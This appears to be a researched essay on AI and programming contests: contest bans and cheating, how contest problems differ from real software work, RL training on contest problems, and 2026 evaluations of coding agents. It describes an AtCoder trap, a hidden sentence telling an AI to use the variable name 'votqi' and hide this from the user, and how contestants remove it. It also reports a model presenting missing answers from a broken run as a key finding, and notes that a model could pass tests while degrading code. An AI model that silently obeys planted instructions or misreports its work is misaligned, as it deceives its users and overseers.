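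AtCoder treats code completion differently because heuristic solutions need much more code, and it decided that typing all of it by hand would be too great a burden. It also thinks that current completion tools, which respond immediately, do little of the reasoning that the contest is meant to test.

AtCoder explained in its survey *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* ("Survey on participation divisions for long AHCs") why it didn't offer a With AI division for the short contests. A problem designed for people with AI might be too laborious for people without it, while traditional problems already leave less and less for contestants with expensive AI plans to work out. For onsite contests, including the World Tour Finals, AtCoder is considering either a human-only format or allowing AI under much tighter limits than in the online With AI division.

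The company doesn't expect bans to last forever. It thinks that writing large amounts of code without AI will become uncommon, and it doesn't want to keep removing permitted features every time the models improve. Once AI is cheap enough, it may provide an official service with a fixed credit limit and ban all others. Everyone would then have the same model and budget, and using them well would be part of the skill. Contestants could no longer gain an advantage by spending more, but they might have too little left to do if the cheap model were very good.

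### Cheating in online rounds

A ban on AI is easy to enforce in a hall in Tokyo, but most contests take place online, with contestants at home. Codeforces has restricted AI since September 2024, when its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, posted a rule that covers everyone in a rated round, including unofficial participants. He left people free to use AI for practice and learning.

Nobody knows how many contestants break such rules. In *Goodbye 2025*, Codeforces user ink65536 (2026) tried to estimate the number from the last round of 2025, when the site removed some participants and recalculated the standings. ink65536 reported rising from rank 3,141 to 3,017, and concluded that 124 of the top 3,000, or about 4.13%, had used AI. The 124 were among the 3,140 people ranked above ink65536, so the share removed was 3.9%. Some of them may not have used AI, because contest sites also remove people for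 copying from one another. But as ink65536 pointed out, the figure leaves out everyone who cheated without getting caught, and that group could be much larger.

AtCoder seems to have set a trap for contestants who use AI to write their code. During Beginner Contest 454 in April 2026, a contestant copied problem D into an online notebook and found a sentence that was invisible on the page. It instructed any AI generating code to use the variable name "votqi" and not to explain it to the user. Anyone who pasted the whole problem into a chatbot would paste this sentence too, and if the chatbot followed the instruction, AtCoder could search the submitted programs for the name. An honest contestant is unlikely to choose "votqi" by chance, so the trap should produce few false accusations.

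The sentence is also easy to avoid once people know about it. In a Codeforces post, *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI*, xhsy20231024 (2026) described it and told readers to delete it after copying a problem in later contests. Contestants can also avoid copying it by retyping the problem in their own words. AtCoder can't rely on code looking machine-written as evidence of cheating either, because its rules allow contestants to bring AI-written code that they prepared beforehand.

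Cheating mainly hurts ordinary contestants. The world's best programmers can still prove themselves at onsite finals, but a student ranked 3,000th has only an online rating, which loses a little value with each undetected cheater ranked above them.

### What contests are for

In explaining its August ban, AtCoder wrote that one of the main attractions of heuristic contests is the process of analysing a problem, forming hypotheses and experimenting to improve a solution. This suggests a purpose beyond finding the best solution, which would now be little reason to hold a contest for humans. Contestants can still go through that process when a stronger machine exists elsewhere, but they miss it if a machine does the work for them.

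Dębiak's history fits this view. He has taken part in programming contests as a hobby for about 20 years, alongside logic puzzles and escape rooms. He recalled that at the 2025 finals other contestants filled several sheets of paper with calculations, while he had one sheet with a few doodles. He attributes his intuition to the hours he has spent on problems, and a person can't get it by reading an AI's finished answer.

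People also enjoy making the problems. traP, a student club at the Institute of Science Tokyo, held a problem-writing event in the autumn of 2026 so that members could take a problem from first idea to public contest. The club ran the resulting contests on the evenings of 27 November and 4 December. In *【writeup】作問ハッカソン 2026 を開催しました！！*, a post about the event, n3 (2026) apologised for publishing late and gave an AtCoder Beginner Contest as the reason. One club's event doesn't show how many people have quit. AtCoder is watching participation numbers and will use them to decide how often to hold short and long heuristic contests.

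The usual comparison is with chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. People kept playing, and Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in 2022. Top players use engines to prepare for games they must play without them. Human championships survived because spectators and players cared about who was the best human player, and tournaments could keep computers out of the playing hall.

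Programming contests could go the same way, and AtCoder's possible human-only finals would closely follow the chess model. In 1998 Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult computers, and for some years such teams were stronger than engines alone. As engines improved, the human partner had less and less to add. The same could happen in the With AI division, and AtCoder already sees it happening to contestants with expensive AI plans.

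The comparison with chess is weaker for the supply of contests. Every chess game starts from the same position, but each programming contest needs new problems that somebody has to invent and test. That work costs money, and the companies that pay for it may care about more than the sport. Some want to find programmers to hire, and OpenAI, which sponsored the finals, also got a public test of its system. Chess players never had to persuade a sponsor that good players would make useful employees. If employers come to value contest skill less, programming contests could lose funding even if people still enjoy them.

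AtCoder has kept running contests so far. The first heuristic contest under the August ban was sponsored by Asprova, which makes production-scheduling software, though the company may have agreed to pay before the finals. Qualification for the 2027 World Tour Finals was under way by April 2026, according to AtCoder's announcement of Heuristic Contest 064 (AtCoder, 2026).

Some competitors do see less point in competing once a machine is stronger than they are. Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even as the top human player he would face an opponent that nobody could defeat. A contestant who wants to be the best at something, and cares little about being the best human, has a good reason to stop.

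### The Atari Homebrew Awards

An organiser may also stop a contest because they no longer have a fair way to decide what deserves a prize. The Atari Homebrew Awards honoured amateur games for old Atari machines, from the 2600 console to the ST and Falcon computers. They began in 2019, and the eighth edition, in February 2026, had 31 categories. On 23 November 2026 their organiser, James, who runs the ZeroPage Homebrew stream, announced that the ninth was cancelled.

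James considered every game released during the year for the awards, so developers didn't have to enter. That became difficult when some developers began using AI to release several games a week. *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (McFerran, 2026) reproduces a statement in which James wrote that developers could now create full games without writing any code. The headline of *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026) quotes him as "not at all interested in giving awards to the output of large language models".

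James looked for a rule that would keep the awards for human work. According to Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026), a complete ban would have excluded talented programmers who had perhaps used AI only for a repetitive job such as entering data. With no restriction, a game an AI made in a few days would have competed against one a person had coded by hand for months. A limit on the amount of AI would have required a way to measure it, and none exists. Some developers wouldn't say what they had used even when he asked several times. Gach (2026), in *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games*, adds that detection software can flag innocent people and that community suspicion can turn into witch hunts.

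AtCoder has an easier task than James in most of its contests. It sets the problem, chooses the start time and can forbid AI for a few hours, or put everyone in one room. James had to judge games that people had made at home over months, with no rules in force while they worked. He also wanted to reward the way a game was made, which nobody can tell from the game alone.

AtCoder's long heuristic contests are closer to James's situation. They run for days, and contestants work at home with access to every AI service. A Human Only Division there will depend heavily on contestants' honesty, which James found he couldn't count on. AtCoder does have one advantage, because people who want to use AI will have their own division and so less reason to hide it.

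James said the awards were suspended. He is continuing his stream and hopes to bring them back in the coming years, once things have settled down.

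## How a contest problem differs from software engineering

AtCoder sets the problem, the time limit and the scoring in its contests. Nobody has that much control in software engineering. Software engineers also write code, but as part of deciding what software should do and then building, checking, running and changing it over time, with and for other people.

| | Contest problem | Software engineering |
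|---|---|---|
| Who states the goal | The problem's writer, fully and in advance | Customers, managers and engineers, who may disagree or change their minds |
| How people check success | The judge runs the program on test inputs | Tests, colleagues' reviews and experience in use |
| Existing code | None, or the contestant's own notes | Often a great deal, mostly by other people |
| How long the result must last | Until the contest ends | Often for years |
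| Who depends on it | The contestant | Customers, other programs and later engineers |
| What a mistake costs | Points or penalty minutes | Anything from a moment's annoyance to a large sum of money |

Plenty of paid work falls between the two columns. For example, a scientist may write a program to draw one graph and then delete it. The book *Software Engineering at Google* distinguishes programming from software engineering mainly by how long people expect the code to last, which can be anything from minutes to decades. Over a decade, nearly everything a program relies on may change, including the operating system, the hardware and other people's code. The book calls software engineering "programming integrated over time". It adds that "clever" is a compliment in programming but an accusation in software engineering, because somebody else will have to understand the code before changing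 it.

Contest problems also differ from software work in how fully the goal is specified, which matters as much as the code's lifespan. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (2024) describes an attempt to design easy contest problems that AI tools couldn't solve alone. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, easily solved an example when it had the full specification. The researchers therefore imitated real software work, where specifications are often ambiguous, by leaving out details that contestants had to discover by asking questions.

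Engineering is harder than contests in some respects, but not all. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) rates programming tasks separately by scope, meaning how much code a change affects, and by logical complexity. Hard contest problems are small in scope and very high in logical complexity. An ordinary business application that stores and displays records needs little difficult reasoning. Some engineering work, such as moving a large system to a new programming language, rates high on both scales. Even moving one project to a new version of Scala, the language it already used, took a year, partly because some of its libraries were incompatible.

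### Counting out-of-order pairs

Suppose contestants have to write a program that takes a list of 200,000 numbers and counts, within two seconds, the pairs that are out of order. A pair is out of order if the earlier number is larger than the later one, so the list 3, 1, 4, 2 has three: 3 and 1, 3 and 2, and 4 and 2.

The obvious program compares all 20 billion or so pairs. At a billion comparisons per second that takes 20 seconds, ten times the limit.

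A faster program counts the pairs while it sorts the list. It uses merge sort, a standard method that splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front numbers. Whenever the program takes a number from the right half, every number remaining in the left half is larger and came earlier in the original list, so the program adds the count of those remaining numbers to its total.

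Given 3, 1, 4, 2, the program sorts the left half into 1, 3 and the right half into 2, 4, and counts one out-of-order pair in each. During the merge it takes 1 from the left, then 2 from the right while 3 is still in the left half, which adds one more pair and gives the correct total of three. If the two front numbers are equal, the program takes the left one first so it doesn't count them as out of order.

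Repeatedly splitting a list of 200,000 numbers in half until each number is on its own takes about 17.6 rounds (log₂ 200,000), and each round handles every number once. The total is about 3.5 million steps. Comparing all pairs would take more than 5,000 times as many.

The program can still fail if it stores the answer in a 32-bit integer, the standard size in many languages, which can't go above about 2.1 billion. A list in reverse order gives an answer of almost 20 billion, so the program will print a wrong number, and a careful problem writer will include such a list in the tests. A contestant can catch such errors by testing extreme cases, and can check the method itself by comparing the slow and fast programs' answers on thousands of short random lists.

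In a contest, the work is over once the judge accepts the program. The problem statement fully specifies what the program should do, and nobody will need to change the program later.

### A checkout that charges customers twice

Suppose an online shop with 10,000 orders a day sometimes charges customers twice. The engineer assigned to the fault starts with 14 emails that customer support collected over three weeks. One customer attached a screenshot with two identical amounts, while another wrote only that the payment "went wrong".

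Some of these customers may not have been charged twice for the same order. A banking app can show a temporary hold and the final payment as separate entries, and a customer may have placed two orders by accident. So before looking for a cause, the engineer has to decide what counts as a double charge, perhaps by asking customers for more details. Nine of the 14 complaints turn out to be genuine.

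The engineer then tries to reproduce the fault by buying a test item 50 times, and the shop charges correctly every time. If the fault affects one order in 5,000, there is a 99% chance that it won't appear in 50 attempts. The engineer next checks the records of the nine orders and finds that the outside company that processes card payments took more than ten seconds to reply each time. The engineer builds a stand-in for that company that replies just as slowly, and finally sees a double charge.

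The cause involves several programs, called services, that send each other messages. The shop's order service waits ten seconds for a reply, gets none, and sends the payment request again. The payment company has already accepted the first request, so it charges the card twice. Each program acts reasonably by itself. Retrying makes sense because messages do get lost, and the payment company can't tell a repeated request from a new purchase of the same item.

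Engineers usually fix this by attaching a unique label to each payment, so that the payment company can recognise a repeat and return the original result instead of charging again. But the engineer has to decide which service creates the label. If the order service makes a new one for every request, the repeats will carry different labels and the fault will remain. If it uses the order number, a customer whose card was declined may try another card and get the old refusal back. The label has to identify a single attempt to pay, so the checkout page should create it when the customer presses the button, and every later service must pass it on unchanged. Another team may run one of those services and have other work scheduled that week.

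Correcting the code doesn't refund the customers. With a clear definition of a double charge, the engineer searches the payment records and finds 42 from the three weeks, so most of the affected customers never complained. Support has already refunded some customers, and others have recovered their money through their banks. A program that refunded all 42 charges would pay some people back twice. The extra payments have also inflated the sales figures, which the finance department may already have reported.

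Releasing the new code is risky because every sale passes through it, so the team first tries it on 1% of orders, or 100 a day. That is enough to notice quickly if payments stop working. But the old code would have double-charged one of those orders only about once every 50 days, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the fault is gone.

The change can also break something that relied on the old behaviour. Google's engineers call this Hyrum's Law: if a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. Their example is the hash table, a way to store data that doesn't guarantee the order in which it lists its contents. Programs depend on the order anyway, and some use it as a source of random numbers. In the shop, an accounting program might require every payment request to have a different reference number and reject the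 ones that now share a label.

After the full release, the two double charges a day should stop. If they arrived at random, two days without one would be good evidence that the fix worked, because the old code would go that long without one only about 2% of the time. But they come in bursts when the payment company is slow, so even a quiet week may mean only that the company wasn't slow that week. The engineer's test with the slow stand-in now passes, but it covers only the cause that the engineer found, and customers pressing the button twice may be another.

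Eventually someone decides the remaining risk is acceptable and closes the case, although no test can confirm that the decision is right. The new code may be shorter than the program for counting pairs.

### Why contest problems suit AI training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. For the counting problem, a computer can run the model's program and assign 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. A full attempt at the checkout fault would need a working copy of the shop, its payment company and its customers, and much of the reward would have to come from opinions that people give weeks later.

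Contest organisers have also given developers many problems with tests. For *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 403 problems from just three years of informatics olympiads, with an average of 60 official tests each. They write that researchers use contest problems to evaluate models partly because solutions are easy to verify. Easy verification is just as useful in training.

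Ginsburg's team at Nvidia, whose system outscored every student at the 2026 IOI, has published its training method in detail. The team collected 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions and from online contest sites. An automated system packaged each problem with its time limit, tests and known solutions, so that a computer could score any new program. The team then checked that correct solutions passed and wrong ones failed.

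The team then trained its small model with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were 1.2 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of them improved on an earlier attempt, so the small model also had examples of how to revise its own work.

For reinforcement learning, the team kept 2,847 training problems with reliable and reasonably fast tests. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. A computer compiled and ran all 1,024 programs and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. The team kept the version of the model that had gone through 39 steps, or about 40,000 attempts.

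In training, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other 15 attempts at the same problem, leaving aside a rescaling step. Suppose four of the 16 programs are correct. A correct program has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and an incorrect one has 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the correct programs more likely and the reasoning that led to the incorrect ones less likely.

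If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another published recipe that uses problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and similar sites, screened out many easy problems for this reason. Very hard problems are wasteful too, because if a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, only about 15% of its groups of 16 will contain a success (1 − 0.99¹⁶). A large collection lets developers choose problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

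In Nvidia's case, though, most of the improvement came from imitation. On the 2025 IOI problems, it raised the small model's score from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and reinforcement learning added only 1.8 points more. Ginsburg's team suspects that the reward carried too little information. An attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and earn a single 0 or 1 at the end, with no indication of which part of the reasoning had been good. For its unofficial run on the 2026 IOI problems, the team used a much larger model without contest-specific reinforcement learning, which would have taken too much computing.

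Automatic checking still matters despite these results. A model trained by imitation can only learn skills its teacher already has, so developers first have to get those skills into some model. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model helped establish reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers as a way to do that.

Contest training can also take fairly little compute. Nous Research trained *NousCoder-14B* by reinforcement learning on 24,000 checkable problems. The training took four days on 48 processors and raised the model's score on a contest benchmark from about 61% to 68%.

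OpenAI hasn't published comparable details about the system that won at AtCoder. According to The Decoder, the company has stressed that it did not train its earlier systems specifically for each contest they entered. It could still have used thousands of past contest problems in general training, and it would be surprising if it had ignored such a convenient source. Ginsburg's team notes that OpenAI's system for the 2024 IOI did use reinforcement learning focused on coding.

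Developers can apply the same method to parts of software engineering by asking a model to repair existing code and rewarding it when the project's tests pass. But the reward covers only what the tests measure. Gu and colleagues give the example of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, often to make it easier to read and extend. A model could pass every test while making the code harder to read and extend.

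### Whether contest skill predicts engineering skill

In 2015 Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said that winning programming contests had been a negative factor for performance on the job there (*Berkson's paradox*, 2015). He suggested that contest winners are used to producing a solution quickly and moving on, which may not suit the work.

*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) describes a mid-2000s study in which a team at Google built a statistical model to find out which features of employees predicted good performance. Bartholomew Furrow, who once led the engineering of Google's Code Jam contest, writes that taking part in programming contests received a negative score. The model did not distinguish the winner of a major tournament from someone who had done badly in a regional round. It also couldn't separate the effects of overlapping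 features, so the score for a single feature was hard to interpret.

Norvig later withdrew the claim. He explained that the correlation appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data.

The replies to his original remark are still useful because they identify a problem with any study of people a firm has already hired. Furrow says that Google gave contests too much weight when hiring in the early 2000s. He got an internship after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience. If a firm relaxes its other requirements for contest winners, the winners it hires may be weaker engineers than their colleagues, even if contests don't make anyone a worse engineer.

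Suppose 100 people apply to a firm. Half are good at contests, half are good engineers, and the two traits are independent. Then 25 applicants are good at both, 25 only at contests, 25 only at engineering, and 25 at neither. The firm hires the 75 who are good at one or both.

Of the 50 employees who are good at contests, 25 are good engineers. The other 25 employees are all good engineers, because the firm would not have hired them otherwise. The correlation between contest skill and engineering skill was zero among the applicants but is −0.5 among the employees, so anyone who studied only the employees might conclude that contests make people worse engineers.

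Hiring can make contest skill look like a handicap even when applicants who have it are more likely to be good engineers. If 30 applicants have both skills, 20 have only contest skill, 20 have only engineering skill, and 30 have neither, then 60% of the applicants who are good at contests are good engineers, compared with 40% of the rest. Among the 70 people hired for having at least one skill, the figures are 60% and 100%.

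Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. A simulation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) reproduced it using traits that vary by degree. Contest skill and job performance had a slight positive correlation in the simulated population. Among the people hired, the correlation stayed positive when the firm hired perfectly but became negative when the firm put too much weight on contests. Such a firm should give contests less weight, but still some.

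Norvig had described a similar pattern in a 2009 interview, which *Interviewing* (2010) quotes. He said that one of the best predictors of success at Google was having received the worst possible score from one interviewer. Presumably Google hired such candidates only if the other interviewers had seen something exceptional in them.

There is no good evidence here that contest winners make worse engineers, and the two skills may well go together in the general population, where most people can't program at all. Even then, the best contestants needn't be the best engineers. *Why the tails come apart* illustrates this with basketball, where height helps but the tallest players aren't the best. Suppose that both skills follow a bell curve among programmers, with a correlation of 0.5. Someone three standard deviations above average in contests, ahead of about 99.9% of programmers, would on average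 be 1.5 standard deviations above average as an engineer, ahead of about 93%. That is very good, but a firm looking for the best engineer would still have to consider more than contest results.

### Why the correlation may not hold for AI

If contest results correlate with job performance among people, the correlation has causes that an AI system may not share. People who do well in contests have usually spent years programming, learn quickly and tolerate frustration, all of which helps at work too. They also have ordinary abilities that contests don't test, such as asking a customer what happened, remembering last month's failure, and hesitating before sending out thousands of refunds. An employer can assume that a human contestant has most of these abilities.

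A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics. The same inference fails for a calculator, which multiplies them instantly but can do little else because its makers built it for arithmetic.

AI developers can also raise a model's contest skill separately from its engineering skill. After Ginsburg's team trained its small model on contest problems, the model scored 48.5% on the 2025 IOI, while a general Nvidia model 18 times its size scored 45.5%. The small model scored slightly lower on two other sets of contest problems. The IOI result doesn't show that the small model is better at software engineering, which the team didn't test. The team also warns that its findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

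OpenAI's system is a less extreme case because its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, a general-purpose product. Whatever made it better at following long arguments and finding its own mistakes probably helps with engineering as well. Contest and engineering performance may even be strongly correlated across AI models, since larger models with better training tend to improve at many tasks together. But evidence for that has to come from testing AI models on engineering tasks, not from the correlation among human programmers.

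### Where contests and engineering overlap

Some engineers work mainly on problems very like AtCoder's. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists delivery routing, crew scheduling, factory planning and power-grid balancing as hard optimisation problems that industries must solve repeatedly. *ALE-Bench* makes the stronger claim that AtCoder's heuristic problems effectively mirror such industrial tasks. Three of its six authors work at AtCoder, which has an interest in promoting that claim.

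Some employers act as if contest skill carries over to work. Asprova, which makes production-scheduling software and has sponsored several heuristic contests, gave the top performers in one of them priority when they applied for jobs, according to the contest page on AtCoder. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the production-planning problem for the contest that Sakana AI's agent won, works on optimisation at ALGO ARTIS, which Sakana AI thanks for hosting that contest. Companies like these have good reason to care about OpenAI's result in the Heuristic division, since a system that finds better schedules than the world's best contestants could probably improve theirs.

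In a contest, the problem writer supplies the scoring formula. At a factory, someone has to decide what makes a good schedule. Managers may disagree about how much overtime is justified to avoid one late order, and a worker may know that two machines in the plan can't run at the same time because they share a power supply. Once people have agreed on the formula and written down the constraints, much of what remains is a heuristic contest problem.

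Exact algorithms matter in ordinary software too. Gu and colleagues describe how engineers sped up the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, making it 20 times faster over the years. This took new designs at several levels of the program, and everyone who used the browser benefited. Such work needs the kind of reasoning the Algorithm division tests, but the engineers also had to choose measurements that reflected how people really use the web.

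Contests also involve debugging and persistence. OpenAI's system failed repeatedly at problem D for hours before it succeeded, and an engineer with a difficult fault may have a similar day. The main difference is that a contestant debugs a short program written that morning, while an engineer often has to understand code that somebody else wrote years ago for reasons nobody recorded. Furrow, who defends contests, claims only that they give contestants a lot of practice at simple things they will do constantly at work, and some practice at complex things they will need occasionally.

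Even the checkout fault contains a few contest problems. To find the double charges among millions of payment records, a program can sort the records by customer and time and compare neighbours instead of comparing every pair. The repair also becomes more like a contest problem once the engineer has built the slow stand-in for the payment company, because an AI system can then try changes until the double charge stops appearing. Before that, somebody had to read 14 vague emails and work out that nine of them described the same fault.

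## How well AI does real software work in late 2026

The model in OpenAI's AtCoder system was comparable to GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's newest public model is Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the direct measurements of engineering work from autumn 2026 used models of this newer generation, so the age of the models can't explain the failures in those measurements.

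### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines what happens when the company's staff hand work to coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to finish a task. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

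These are research tasks at an AI company, but many are software engineering. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build its infrastructure. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. A training run that goes wrong often leaves a visible sign, such as an error message or a sudden jump in a graph. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and keep it fast for many users at once, which is more like repairing the shop's checkout.

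An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It had updated the method by November.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better, because tasks with no clear outcome often need judgement. The human times are uncertain too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had a similar problem when it estimated the hours of work in 7,524 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It took the median of three models' estimates, but it gave the models one pull request at a time, so their estimates couldn't account for whether somebody had written the code earlier for another project.

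The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. If they learned to keep the tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise without the agents improving. If they came to trust agents with harder work, it would fall. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, so the doubling from 23% to 46% doesn't measure ability alone. The 46% also covers only delegated tasks, so it doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of the researchers' work.

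An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If the person checks the result and does the whole task by hand when it is wrong, the expected time is the checking time plus 0.54 × 3 hours, so the agent saves time if checking takes under 83 minutes. At the 25% success rate for serving code, the limit is 45 minutes. While a contest judge checks a program in seconds, an engineer may need an afternoon to find out whether serving code works under heavy traffic.

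OpenAI's researchers evidently find the trade worthwhile. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI grader.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

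### Work judged by the standard for employees

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. Epoch graded the output against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

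In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected the same work from a human or sent it back for changes every time, so the score doesn't measure how close the models were to replacing anyone. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement.

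A program that runs without crashing may still produce a meaningless result. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The program had not crashed, and a person had to notice that its result made no sense.

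In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Those two models had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

However, Epoch's choice of tasks makes total failure more likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, only tasks that AI can't yet do will remain, no matter how many AI has already automated.

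Only part of Epoch's work is software engineering. Lee's separate breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. That three-point gap is almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index.

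GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar weakness on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect score on Vals AI's olympiad problems in October, so excellent contest results don't guarantee a lead in engineering.

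### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The model may finish much sooner than a person would.

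In January, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's latest update to its time horizons, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The leading models' time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

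A working week is far longer than OpenAI's own figures would suggest. METR's curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks:

success rate / failure rate = (h / t)^k

OpenAI's October success rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. Using the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives k ≈ 0.66 and h ≈ 2.2 hours. The curve therefore predicts 50% success at about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week, and 80% success only for tasks of about 16 minutes. A fit to two data points is crude, but the gap between 2.2 and 40 hours is too large for that to explain.

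Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using data from OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. The ratio drops to 33 when Naam uses the same models for both figures. The METR figures in this comparison are converted from Epoch's index, which adds some uncertainty.

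Naam concludes that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do at work, but part of the gap comes from differences in what people measured. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that agents finished without help, so a four-hour job that needed one short correction doesn't count. Researchers may also have asked for things that nobody could have done, such as making a bad idea work. METR times people who are new to the code, while an OpenAI researcher who knows it well might do the same job in a fraction of the time, so the job would be rated as shorter.

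Even so, the remaining gap is probably real, and METR's results suggest a cause. Its November update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon comes mainly from tasks whose results a computer can check, as in a contest.

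### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Many engineering benchmarks take real bug reports from open-source projects and count a fix as successful if the project's tests pass. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can still reject such a fix because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover.

METR checked how often that happens in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR also had them review some of the original human fixes and adjusted the results for how often they rejected those.

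The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so all were older than the AtCoder system. They also had only one try, while a human contributor would normally get comments and submit a better version. The share of rejected changes may well be smaller now. But a higher score on the same tests wouldn't show that, because the maintainers rejected these changes for faults the tests had missed.

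An earlier METR exercise had worse results. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests on 38% of them. None of its changes was ready to merge, mostly because of missing tests or documentation, or poor code quality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed. Those changes could still save time on a longer task, but only for someone who could see what was wrong with them.

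### Whether developers work faster with AI

METR's best-known study of developers is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

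METR repeated the trial later that year with better tools and lists the follow-up in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a small slowdown.

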